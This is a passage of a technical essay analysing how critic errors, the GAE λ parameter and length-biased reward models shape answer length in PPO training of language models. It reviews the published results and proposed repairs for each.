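| 200 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0.60 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| 380 | 0.68 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| 399 | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0.95, each false rise counts 5% less than the one before it, so the rises add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. In the last few dozen tokens, the final error outweighs them, because it averages −0.2 (the average reward of 0.5 minus the critic's final prediction of 0.7). At λ = 1, the later rises cancel, so the average advantage is 0.5 minus the critic's current prediction.

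At λ = 1, the false advantages are mostly larger, but they cancel in the expected update because they are the same for every token the policy might write next. At λ = 0.95, every token that continues the answer for a while gets the same false advantage of 0.02, but the end token does not. After 100 tokens the critic's prediction of 0.4 is too low, so stopping has an average advantage of 0.1, compared with 0.02 for continuing, and the update favours stopping. After 300 tokens its prediction of 0.6 is too high, so stopping has an average advantage of −0.1 and the update favours continuing. The slope of the predictions is the same in both cases.

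This holds for any critic. Let Δ(s) be the critic's prediction minus the true value, with Δ = 0 after the end token. An expansion that Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, derive for blocks of tokens gives, for ordinary GAE,

average advantage = true advantage − Δ(s_t) + (1 − λ)[Δ(s_{t+1}) + λΔ(s_{t+2}) + λ²Δ(s_{t+3}) + …]

The term −Δ(s_t) is the harmless baseline error. The remaining term is a weighted average of the critic's errors at later prefixes, mostly those within the next 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. This term pushes the policy towards prefixes that the critic overrates. It is zero when the policy stops, because no prefix follows. Answers therefore get shorter if the critic underrates unfinished text and longer if the critic overrates it.

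An error that depends on remaining length affects which tokens the policy favors, as well as when it stops. Suppose the critic subtracts 0.001 from the true value for each token it predicts will remain. Its prediction again rises by 0.001 with each ordinary token, but it drops when a token makes a long continuation more likely. In the earlier probe experiment, the word "Wait" raised the predicted remaining length by about 73 tokens. With this critic and λ = 0.95, "Wait" would receive about 0.07 less advantage than an equally useful word that did not change the predicted length. The policy would learn to avoid rechecking its work and to stop early. At λ = 1, neither effect would occur on average.

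### A theorem about the loss

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that PPO with λ below 1 favours short answers when the reward is positive and long answers when it is negative. Fatemi and colleagues state their theorem for an answer of T tokens, with γ = 1 and a non-zero reward R on the last token only. They assume that the critic's prediction changes by at most a small amount η from one token to the next, and that the final error, D = R − V(s_T), has the same sign as R. They treat the loss on each token as proportional to the negative of its advantage and average this loss over the answer.

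The final error contributes to every token's advantage, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, counting backwards from the end. In a long answer these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), whatever the length. Dividing by T gives

average loss ∝ −D / (T(1 − λ)), with an error of up to about η/(1 − λ), if λ < 1

average loss ∝ −D, with an error of up to about ηT/2, if λ = 1

With λ = 0.95 and D = −0.2, the main term of the loss is 0.04 for a failed answer of 100 tokens and 0.004 for one of 1,000 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer failed answers because their loss is smaller. The loss is negative for successful answers, and most negative for short ones.

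The error term is often too large for this comparison. If η is 0.001, as in the false-slope example, the error can be as large as 0.02, or five times the main term at 1,000 tokens. The main term is certain to dominate only if |D| is larger than ηT. However, the bound assumes the worst case, in which all the critic's changes go in the same direction.

A more basic problem is that training changes token probabilities by following the gradient, treating the advantages as fixed numbers, rather than by comparing the losses of different answers. Adding 1 to every advantage lowers the average loss by 1, but without length normalisation it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the level of the loss does not determine which way the policy moves. Length normalisation, which divides by T, does influence length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found it in several popular open-source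 PPO implementations, but it also affects methods without a critic.

The sign of the critic's error, rather than the sign of the reward, determines whether the update favours longer or shorter answers. Suppose a policy always fails a problem and receives −0.5, and the critic predicts −0.3 at every prefix. At λ = 0.95, the end token has an advantage of −0.2, the token 20 places earlier has −0.07, and tokens more than 100 places earlier have almost none. Where the policy could either stop or write several hundred more tokens, the update favours writing more, as the theorem predicts. If the critic predicted −0.5, every advantage would be zero, and if it predicted −0.7, the update would favour stopping.

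The argument of Fatemi and colleagues depends on the critic's prediction staying between zero and the reward. They argue that it stays there because the value network starts near zero and a penalty keeps its predictions close to the previous ones. However, the previous predictions also move towards the reward with each update, so the penalty slows the critic but should not stop it from reaching the reward. On an unsolvable problem, the pressure towards longer answers should therefore fade as the critic learns.

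It could last longer on problems with mixed results if the critic's predictions stay too close to the average reward. In the earlier example, the critic predicts 0.4 for a prefix with a true value of 0.1, and 0.6 for one with a true value of 0.9. At λ = 0.95, stopping has an average advantage of −0.3 at the first prefix and +0.3 at the second, while a long continuation has an average advantage close to zero at both. The policy would then learn to prolong likely failures and cut short likely successes. This is the theorem's pattern, but here it results from the critic's predictions being too close to the average.

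### The claim about λ = 1

Fatemi and colleagues also suggest that λ = 1 may favour short answers whether or not they are correct, because the error term grows with T. This suggestion conflicts with the result that a baseline depending only on the prefix leaves the expected update unchanged. It also does not follow from the theorem, which bounds the size of the error but not its sign. The bound is loose as well. It is 10 for 20,000 tokens and η = 0.001, but no advantage at λ = 1 can exceed 2 if rewards and predictions lie between −1 and 1.

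Their claim that λ = 1 makes long answers noisier has better support. Wei and colleagues show that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the average squared gradient for each decision is bounded, the variance of a simple policy gradient without a baseline grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions. This noise comes from summing more random terms, and it would exist even if the critic's errors did not grow with length.

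In one λ = 1 run on four unsolved olympiad problems, the critic's training targets began to grow exponentially at around step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the critic's early and late predictions. But at λ = 1 those differences cancel and the target is exactly the reward, so something outside the theorem's set-up, such as an additional reward term or a programming error, must have caused the growth. A second λ = 1 run, on four solvable problems, shortened answers but took many more steps than a λ = 0.95 run on eight problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained stably at λ = 1 while its answers grew longer.

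### Experiments on hard and solvable problems

To test the theorem, Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, using λ = 0.95. Answers grew longer as the policy loss fell, as predicted. This correlation is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because the loss is divided by length and would shrink whatever made the answers grow.

They also trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 16%, 25% and 37.5% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and answers became shorter on every set. GRPO has no critic and no λ, so generalized advantage estimation cannot be the only explanation for the shortening.

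The largest reductions came from PPO training on just eight problems from the MATH dataset. The table compares the models before and after.

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
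| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Answers became much shorter, and mathematical accuracy fell slightly. Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, but only because of the multiple-choice science questions in MMLU-STEM. The team chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, so the table shows results from a favourable point in training.

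These runs do not separate the effect of λ from other pressures on length. The extra penalty for answers without a boxed result discouraged answers that reached the 20,000-token cap. Long answers were also more often wrong, so even a correct policy update would tend to shorten them. A stronger test would be to train on the same problems at several values of λ, with and without length normalisation, and record the critic's average error at the end token.

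### Letting λ grow with the answer

A fixed λ below 1 gives the reward little influence on the early tokens of a long answer. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed length-adaptive GAE, which sets a separate λ for each answer. The ByteDance team made 1/(1 − λ), roughly the number of tokens over which GAE collects errors, proportional to the answer's total length, L:

1/(1 − λ) = αL, so λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

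The constant α is the fraction of the answer over which errors accumulate. The next table shows the final error's weight in the first token's advantage, which is λ^L.

| Rule | λ at 100 tokens | Weight at 100 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.95 | about 10⁻²²³ |
| Fixed λ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| α = 0.05 | 0.80 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
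| α = 0.4 | 0.975 | 0.08 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.993 | 0.51 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

For long answers, the weight approaches e^(−1/α), which does not depend on length. VAPO used α = 0.05, so the first token still received practically none of the reward signal. But the rule extended the reward's reach from about the last 20 tokens to about the last 5% of the answer, which is 500 tokens in a 10,000-token answer. For answers shorter than 400 tokens, the rule gives a λ below 0.95, so it relies on the critic more than the fixed setting does.

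A higher λ should weaken the effect of critic errors on length. Suppose the critic underrates all unfinished text by 0.2, and the policy can either stop or write another 300 tokens. With λ = 0.95, this error raises the estimated advantage of stopping by 0.2 relative to continuing. With λ = 0.998, the value for a 10,000-token answer at α = 0.05, the difference falls to 0.09 because the final reward corrects more of the error.

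### The cost of using the final length

Length-adaptive GAE sets λ from the response's total length, which is unknown when the policy chooses a token, so the token's advantage is computed with a λ that depends on what the policy writes later. Venkatraman and colleagues note that with a fixed λ, even one below 1, a perfect critic keeps the expected update correct. When λ depends on total length, the expected update can be wrong even with a perfect critic.

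For example, suppose a token leaves the true value at 0.5. Twenty tokens later, it becomes clear whether the answer will be correct and end at 100 tokens or be wrong and run to 10,000, two equally likely outcomes. A perfect critic's prediction then moves by +0.5 or −0.5. The original token's true advantage is zero, and with any fixed λ its estimated advantage would also average zero. With α = 0.05, the +0.5 is multiplied by 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01 and the −0.5 by 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96, so the average estimate is −0.24. With α = 1.5, it is only −0.03.

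The rule gives more weight to changes in value in long answers. This makes the estimated advantage of tokens that might lead to long answers too low when such answers tend to fail, and too high when they tend to succeed. The example is extreme, and no published experiment appears to have measured this effect in training. Basing λ on elapsed position, or on a forecast made from the prefix, would avoid using the final length.

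Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, a short critique without experiments, ask whether the formula is theoretically optimal or just a well-tuned heuristic, and warn that results may be sensitive to α. "Heuristic" seems right, because the derivation doesn't require the reach to grow in direct proportion to length.

### Results with length-adaptive λ

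VAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with seven changes to ordinary PPO, including the pretrained critic and separate λ values from Yuan and colleagues. The model scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% with ordinary PPO and 50% with DAPO, a critic-free variant of GRPO. With ordinary PPO, answers shrank until the model gave results without reasoning. VAPO's answers grew longer than DAPO's.

The ByteDance team removed each change in turn. The score was 45% without length-adaptive GAE, 33% without separate λ values, and 11% without critic pretraining. The adaptive rule therefore seems important, but less so than fixing the critic. On answers of thousands of tokens, the rule gives a much higher λ than the 0.95 that the team considered standard. A fixed value such as 0.998 might have produced much of the same gain, so the comparison does not establish that λ has to vary between answers.

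Gong and colleagues compared adaptive λ with λ = 1 by training Qwen3-8B-Base with pretrained critics. PPO's average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 38.9% with α = 0.2 and 38.8% with λ = 1, so adapting λ made almost no difference. The benefit of adapting λ in VAPO may therefore have come largely from avoiding a λ that was too low.

Later users have used much larger values of α. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set α = 1.5 in a method for tool-use tasks, which they also used in training the open model GLM-5.2. The original VAPO recipe soon collapsed in their asynchronous set-up, where the policy can change while an answer is still being generated. Their method also updated the critic more often and masked tokens whose probability had changed too much, so the result does not show the effect of α alone.

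Wei and colleagues did vary α, in PPO training on mathematics. Their explanation compares the direction of an average update with the direction of the true policy gradient. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine similarity between the two is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures noise and c is the similarity that would remain with an unlimited batch. Take invented values of c = 0.6 and ν = 1,000 for a method that relies heavily on its critic, and c = 1 and ν = 10,000 for one without a critic. At 100 answers the critic's method is ahead, at 0.18 to 0.10. At 10,000 it is behind, at 0.57 to 0.71. If length-related errors in the critic lower c, a larger batch will reproduce their effect on length more consistently.

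The training results fit this account. GRPO overtook PPO at batches of about 1,000 answers when α was 0.1, but the two methods were about equal at large batches when α was 0.5 or 1.5. Wei and colleagues compared accuracy, so these runs do not show whether the bias at α = 0.1 also changed answer length.

### Discounting only at surprising tokens

Segmental advantage estimation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, reduces the number of critic predictions in each advantage. It divides an answer wherever the policy wrote a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2, since such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. The advantages follow

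A_t = δ_t + λ_t A_{t+1}

where λ_t is 1 within a segment and λ at a boundary. If boundaries are 20 tokens apart and λ is 0.95, the reward keeps a weight of 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. With ordinary GAE the weight would be about 5 × 10⁻²³.

This should help most with errors that vary from one part of an answer to another, and less with a constant error. If the critic underrates all unfinished text by 0.2, the error still favors stopping over writing another 1,000 tokens by about 0.18. For a continuation of 200 tokens, which crosses ten boundaries, this bias falls to 0.08.

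Gong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the bias that tightens as segments get longer. They assume equal segments and a critic whose possible error grows exponentially with distance from the end. The bound overstates the harmful bias because it includes the error in the current prediction, which cancels in the policy update. When they tried equal segments, learning did not become more efficient, so the choice of boundaries seems to matter in a way the proof does not capture.

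In the Qwen3-8B-Base comparison, the segmental method averaged 41.0%, about two points above PPO with either α = 0.2 or λ = 1. It also did better than λ = 1 on 4- and 14-billion-parameter models and in coding and science. To test the advantage estimates more directly, the researchers sampled 32 continuations from the start and end of stretches of text and used the difference in success rate as a reference advantage. The segmental estimates correlated with this reference better than ordinary GAE did at any λ they tried. The reference gave every token in a stretch the same value, which may suit a method that does not discount within segments. The researchers did not test whether the improved estimates changed answer length.

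### Controlled changes to the critic

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* tests several repairs one after another on the small set of solvable problems described earlier. To keep the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards, Qi and colleagues converted the output of its last layer, z, with

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

Bounding the critic's predictions made training more stable at λ = 0.99. The predictions can still change with response length, but if they are limited to a reward range of 0 to 1, a false rise of 0.001 per token can last for at most 1,000 tokens.

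They then trained the critic on final rewards and stopped rescaling the advantages. Rescaling had increased the size of the advantages as the policy improved, and removing it gave similar training rewards and better accuracy on held-out problems. Finally, they adopted length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4, which learned faster than λ = 1 and lost less held-out accuracy late in training than a fixed λ of 0.99. They judged these steps by reward, held-out accuracy and the critic's fit, so each step's separate effect on answer length remains unknown.

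In larger experiments, Qi and colleagues compared the full recipe with a critic-based method that already used length-adaptive GAE and trained its critic on final rewards. The full recipe differed only in its bounded predictions and unscaled advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the comparison method stopped improving on AIME 2025 within 100 steps while the full recipe reached a much higher accuracy, so adapting λ alone did not make up for the other faults.

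Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's fit, can hide such faults. In *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a critic that started as a copy of the policy had an explained variance of about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tool use when policy training began. The variance of its errors was therefore about four times that of its targets on mathematics and six times on tool use. Explained variance took another 20 to 26 steps to reach zero, and Bai and colleagues blame these early errors for the policy's slow start. That explanation fits tool use better than mathematics, where training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after explained variance had become positive.

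Explained variance near 1 can also be misleading. When Qi and colleagues used λ = 0.99 for the critic's targets, explained variance quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable. These targets contain the critic's own later predictions, so the critic can match them without predicting the reward.

A critic that responds only to length could pass this check. Suppose every answer has 10,000 tokens, half of the answers are correct, and the critic's prediction rises steadily from 0 to 1 over each answer, regardless of its content. The critic's explained variance is about 0.97 against targets with λ = 0.99, but −0.33 against the actual rewards.

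## Reward models that favour long answers, and what a critic does with the bias

A critic can help make answers longer even when all its predictions are correct. In training on human preferences, the reward comes from a reward model, and many reward models score long answers higher than their quality justifies. To predict such a score, the critic also has to predict length. The policy update then credits the tokens that lead to longer answers.

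### The early evidence

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has questions that call for long answers, labelled with human preferences; Stack has technical questions, labelled using user votes; and RLCD has conversations, labelled automatically. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

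Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then grouped answers into length ranges 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range. On WebGPT only 2% of the reward gain remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which limited the growth in length, 15% of the gain remained.

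In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded length alone:

R = 1 − |T/T* − 1|

T is the answer's total length and T* is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the original model, with average lengths in brackets. Simulated annotators based on OpenAI models picked the winners. The method in the last column used no training. It sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest.

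| Dataset | PPO with reward model | PPO with length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model. The annotators may have favoured long answers too, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answer and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from lengthening its answers through repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive ones instead. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

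"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) traced the bias mainly to the reward model. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty or leaving out very long answers, usually reduced the growth in length but never eliminated it. The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. A rule that always chose the longer answer would have agreed with 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But the reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs, and when they scored one clearly higher, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one. A small set of easy examples may have turned a mild imbalance into a strong bias.

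### Tests of newer reward models

*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models needed the prompt. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with human preferences 57.9% of the time with the original prompt, 58.2% with the prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt", and 56.3% with a random prompt. The preferred answer was also the longer one in 59.8% of cases, so length alone could have produced this accuracy. But when a prompt requested a length and only one of two answers met it, the reward models chose that answer about half the time, no better than chance.

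The effect of an extra token on reward depends on the answer's length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to reward as a function of length. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. The bias also made reward models less accurate when the preferred answer was the shorter one. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when it was the longer one and 56.9% when it was the shorter one. For Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%.

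These correlations do not show whether length itself raises the reward, because longer answers usually contain more information. To separate the two, Kim, Oh and Lee (*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers at a different length with the same meaning, and used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning. They then checked whether the reward model's preference between two answers reversed when they replaced one with its rewrite. In 47.4% of 49,861 pairs, the preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons. Annotators had preferred the longer answer in all these pairs, so the share is probably lower in ordinary preference data.

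The direction of the bias has since changed in some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard leaderboard, on grade-school mathematics. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, using correct answers that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older model based on the DeBERTa network did so more often when the correct answers were long. Several newer models did so less often, because they scored more of the concise wrong answers above the long correct ones. A padded correct answer may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score above a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

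Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the same five reward models on 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.17 for the DeBERTa model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer ones. These correlations are far below those that Singhal and colleagues found, though the prompts and policies differed. Training can still exploit a reward model's preference for length, even with an algorithm such as GRPO that has no critic. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers.

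### When people have reason to prefer length

Some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often rate a detailed explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer. Cai and colleagues object to methods that force quality and length to be unrelated, because length can be part of what the user asked for.

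Removing too much of the correlation between length and reward can make a reward model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues review an experiment in which two repairs, balancing the data by length and scoring length separately, more than doubled the reward model's error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. They also describe a GRPO run scored against a written checklist. Judges rated the resulting answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and worse overall, so extra length can add real information and still make an answer worse.

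Length bias is only the part of the reward that length adds when quality stays the same. Singhal and colleagues' reward models made most of their confident mistakes in favour of longer answers, and preferences reversed when Kim and colleagues kept the meaning fixed. Legitimate preferences for detail cannot explain either result.

### What an accurate critic learns

No published experiment appears to have traced a reward model's length bias through a trained critic, so what follows is a theoretical argument. Suppose the reward model's score for a finished answer is

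R = Q + aT

where Q is the score that the answer's quality deserves, T is its total length and a is the unjustified bonus per token. With γ = 1 and no KL penalty, the correct value of a prefix is

V(s_t) = E[Q | s_t] + a E[T | s_t]

An accurate critic therefore predicts expected quality plus a times expected total length. The tokens already written count here, because the reward model scores the whole answer at the end. If the total length is certain from the start, the length term stays constant throughout the answer. It changes only when a token changes the expected total:

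δ_t = (change in expected quality) + a × (change in expected total length)

Suppose a = 0.001 and the expected total length is 300 tokens. The policy then writes "Additionally", which raises the expected length to 420. If expected quality stays the same, the word has an advantage of 0.001 × 120 = 0.12. If the policy had a 20% chance of writing this word, the expected length after the alternatives averages 270 tokens, since 0.2 × 420 + 0.8 × 270 = 300, so their average advantage is −0.03. The update makes "Additionally" more likely, and would do so even if the word lowered expected quality by 0.1, because its advantage would still be 0.02.

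Subtracting a prediction that includes the length bonus leaves part of the bonus in the update. The critic's prediction before a token includes only the bonus for the length expected at that point, so any increase that the token causes remains in its advantage. An accurate critic thus assigns the reward model's bias to the tokens that lead to longer continuations, and gives a negative advantage to an end token that stops the answer earlier than expected.

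When the critic is accurate, the average advantage is the same at every λ, but the noise differs. If the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the length bonus adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the first token's advantage at λ = 1. At λ = 0, that advantage reflects only how the token changed the critic's forecast. With a better critic and a lower λ, the policy might therefore need fewer answers to learn to exploit a length bias.

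If the bias is not linear in length, the critic has to predict the average bonus instead of the average length. Suppose the bonus is 0.001 per token for the first 100 tokens and zero after that. A word that raises the expected length from 300 to 420 tokens would not change the expected bonus, provided the answer was certain to exceed 100 tokens either way. If the bias is linear but the reward model penalises length, a is negative, and at a = −0.001 the same word would have an advantage of −0.12. A KL penalty of 0.001 per token would exactly cancel a bonus of 0.001 per token.

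### Critics that miss the length bonus

A less accurate critic may pass on only part of the bias. Suppose a = 0.001 again, and a policy's answers are all equally good and average 300 tokens. At certain prefixes, the policy is equally likely to stop or to write exactly 200 more tokens. Continuing always earns 0.2 more reward than stopping, so its advantage should be 0.2 higher.

The next table shows the actual difference for three critics. One is accurate, another always predicts the average bonus of 0.3, and the third predicts 0.001 for each token already written. A fresh copy of the reward model might behave like the third critic if its bias also applied to unfinished text.

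| Critic | λ = 1, at either prefix | λ = 0.95, after 100 tokens | λ = 0.95, after 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Always predicts 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Predicts 0.001 per token written | +0.2 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

At λ = 1, the choice of critic doesn't change the average update, because each prediction is only a baseline. At λ = 0.95, with the critic that always predicts 0.3, continuing gets almost no credit for a bonus that arrives 200 tokens later, so its advantage is near zero. Stopping after 400 tokens has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the update favours stopping. Stopping after 100 tokens has an advantage of −0.2, so the update favours continuing. Answers therefore move towards the average length. With the critic that counts tokens, about a tenth of the incentive to continue remains.

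Both faulty critics partly protect the policy from the reward model's bias, but probably not for long, because the critic trains on rewards that include the length bonus and the probe experiments suggest that its hidden states already contain a usable prediction of length. A critic that fails to predict length may also fail to predict improvements in quality, which the policy needs to learn.

### Measuring the length term

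An experimenter could test the derivation by adding a known length bonus to an existing reward. Two critics with the same starting weights would train on the same set of answers from one frozen policy, one with the original reward and the other with an extra 0.001 per token. At each prefix, the difference between their predictions, divided by 0.001, should equal the expected total length, which can be estimated independently by sampling continuations. Plotting the critics' estimate against the sampled one on new prompts should give a line with a slope of 1 if the second critic has learned the length term, or a flat line if it has learned only the average bonus.

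The experimenter could then look for tokens that sharply change the expected length and compare their advantages under the two critics. A token that adds 120 expected tokens should have an advantage 0.12 higher under the second critic. If lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, averaging over 128 continuations would estimate each expected length to within about 18 tokens, enough to detect such a jump. With a real reward model, a is unknown, but rewrites like those of Kim and colleagues could be used to estimate it.

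The length-only runs of Singhal and colleagues would make an even simpler test. Their reward depended only on length, so an accurate critic would have been predicting only length, apart from the KL penalty. On WebGPT, each extra token up to the target added 1/156, or about 0.006, to the reward.

### Repairing the reward model

Because an accurate critic passes the bias on, improving the critic cannot remove it. The repair has to change the reward.

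ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two output heads. Training pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. This removes only a linear relation, so it can miss a nonlinear length bias. Zhao and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and train the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks so that the fitted curve follows the bias as it changes.

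The table compares these methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of results give accuracy when the preferred answer was longer and when it was shorter. For the last two columns, each reward model chose the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared these with the original model's answers, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Chosen length | Adjusted win rate |
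|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 tokens | 68.3% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 tokens | 69.2% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 tokens | 71.4% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 tokens | 72.6% |

The fitted curve evened out accuracy the most, and overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%. But the small network learns any relation between length and reward, including a legitimate one, so some of the accuracy lost on longer answers may reflect a real preference for detail. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy with PPO, so they did not test how a critic responds to the corrected reward.

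Kim and colleagues used PPO with a reward model they had retrained on two kinds of pairs, one with the length advantage removed and one with answers of equal length but different content. Compared with PPO on the original reward model, this shortened the policy's answers by 45% and raised its length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from 19.0% to 37.2%. Their version of ODIN shortened answers slightly more, but its win rate was only 12.2%.

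The repaired reward model was weak. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance, so it no longer favoured the longer answer but could not identify the better one. The repair may also have made the model favour short answers. PPO left answer length almost unchanged with the unrepaired model but nearly halved it with the repaired one, which a reward neutral about length should not have done unless shorter answers were better for other reasons.

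Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it. They take the average hidden state for long correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length one to obtain a direction p. They then remove this direction from each hidden state h:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

Across the five models, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

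Other methods keep length information where it is useful. Cai and colleagues train the reward model to score an answer higher with its original prompt than with a version that adds a length limit the answer breaks. The answer is the same in both cases, so a general preference for long answers cannot help the model tell them apart. *CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps and so resemble critics. It lowers the score by a fixed penalty per unit of length and by a learned estimate of the reward that comes from a wordy style.

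Any such repair also requires an updated critic. Suppose a team removes the bonus of 0.001 per token but continues PPO with a critic whose values still include it. In the earlier example, at λ = 0.95, stopping after 100 tokens would have an advantage of −0.2 and continuing about +0.1. The update would therefore still favour longer answers until the critic adapted, even though the reward no longer did. Pretraining the critic on the repaired reward before changing the policy should prevent this.

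### Corrections that work only on average

A correction can remove the correlation between length and reward across a dataset without removing it within each prompt. One published method fits reward against length over answers to many prompts and subtracts the fitted curve from each score. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench when this method was applied to 33 reward models. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five models they had measured, again using 64 answers per prompt. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 within prompts. When one of the five, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was used to choose answers to mathematics problems, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

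Suppose essay prompts get answers of 500 tokens and factual prompts get answers of 100 tokens, and the reward model scores the essays 0.5 higher for reasons unrelated to length. A line fitted to reward against length across all the answers has a slope of 0.5/400 = 0.00125 per token. Subtracting it makes the two groups' average scores equal, but it also penalises longer answers to the same prompt by 0.00125 per token, where there was no length bias before.

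When training with a critic, what matters is the relation between length and reward within each prompt. An accurate critic's first prediction already includes any difference in average reward between prompts, so this difference does not affect the advantages. The new penalty does affect them, and a word that adds 120 tokens to the expected length would have its advantage reduced by 0.15.

### When less length brings other problems

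Correcting for length bias can also worsen other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a current reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 0.04 or 0.08 per token from the reward and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
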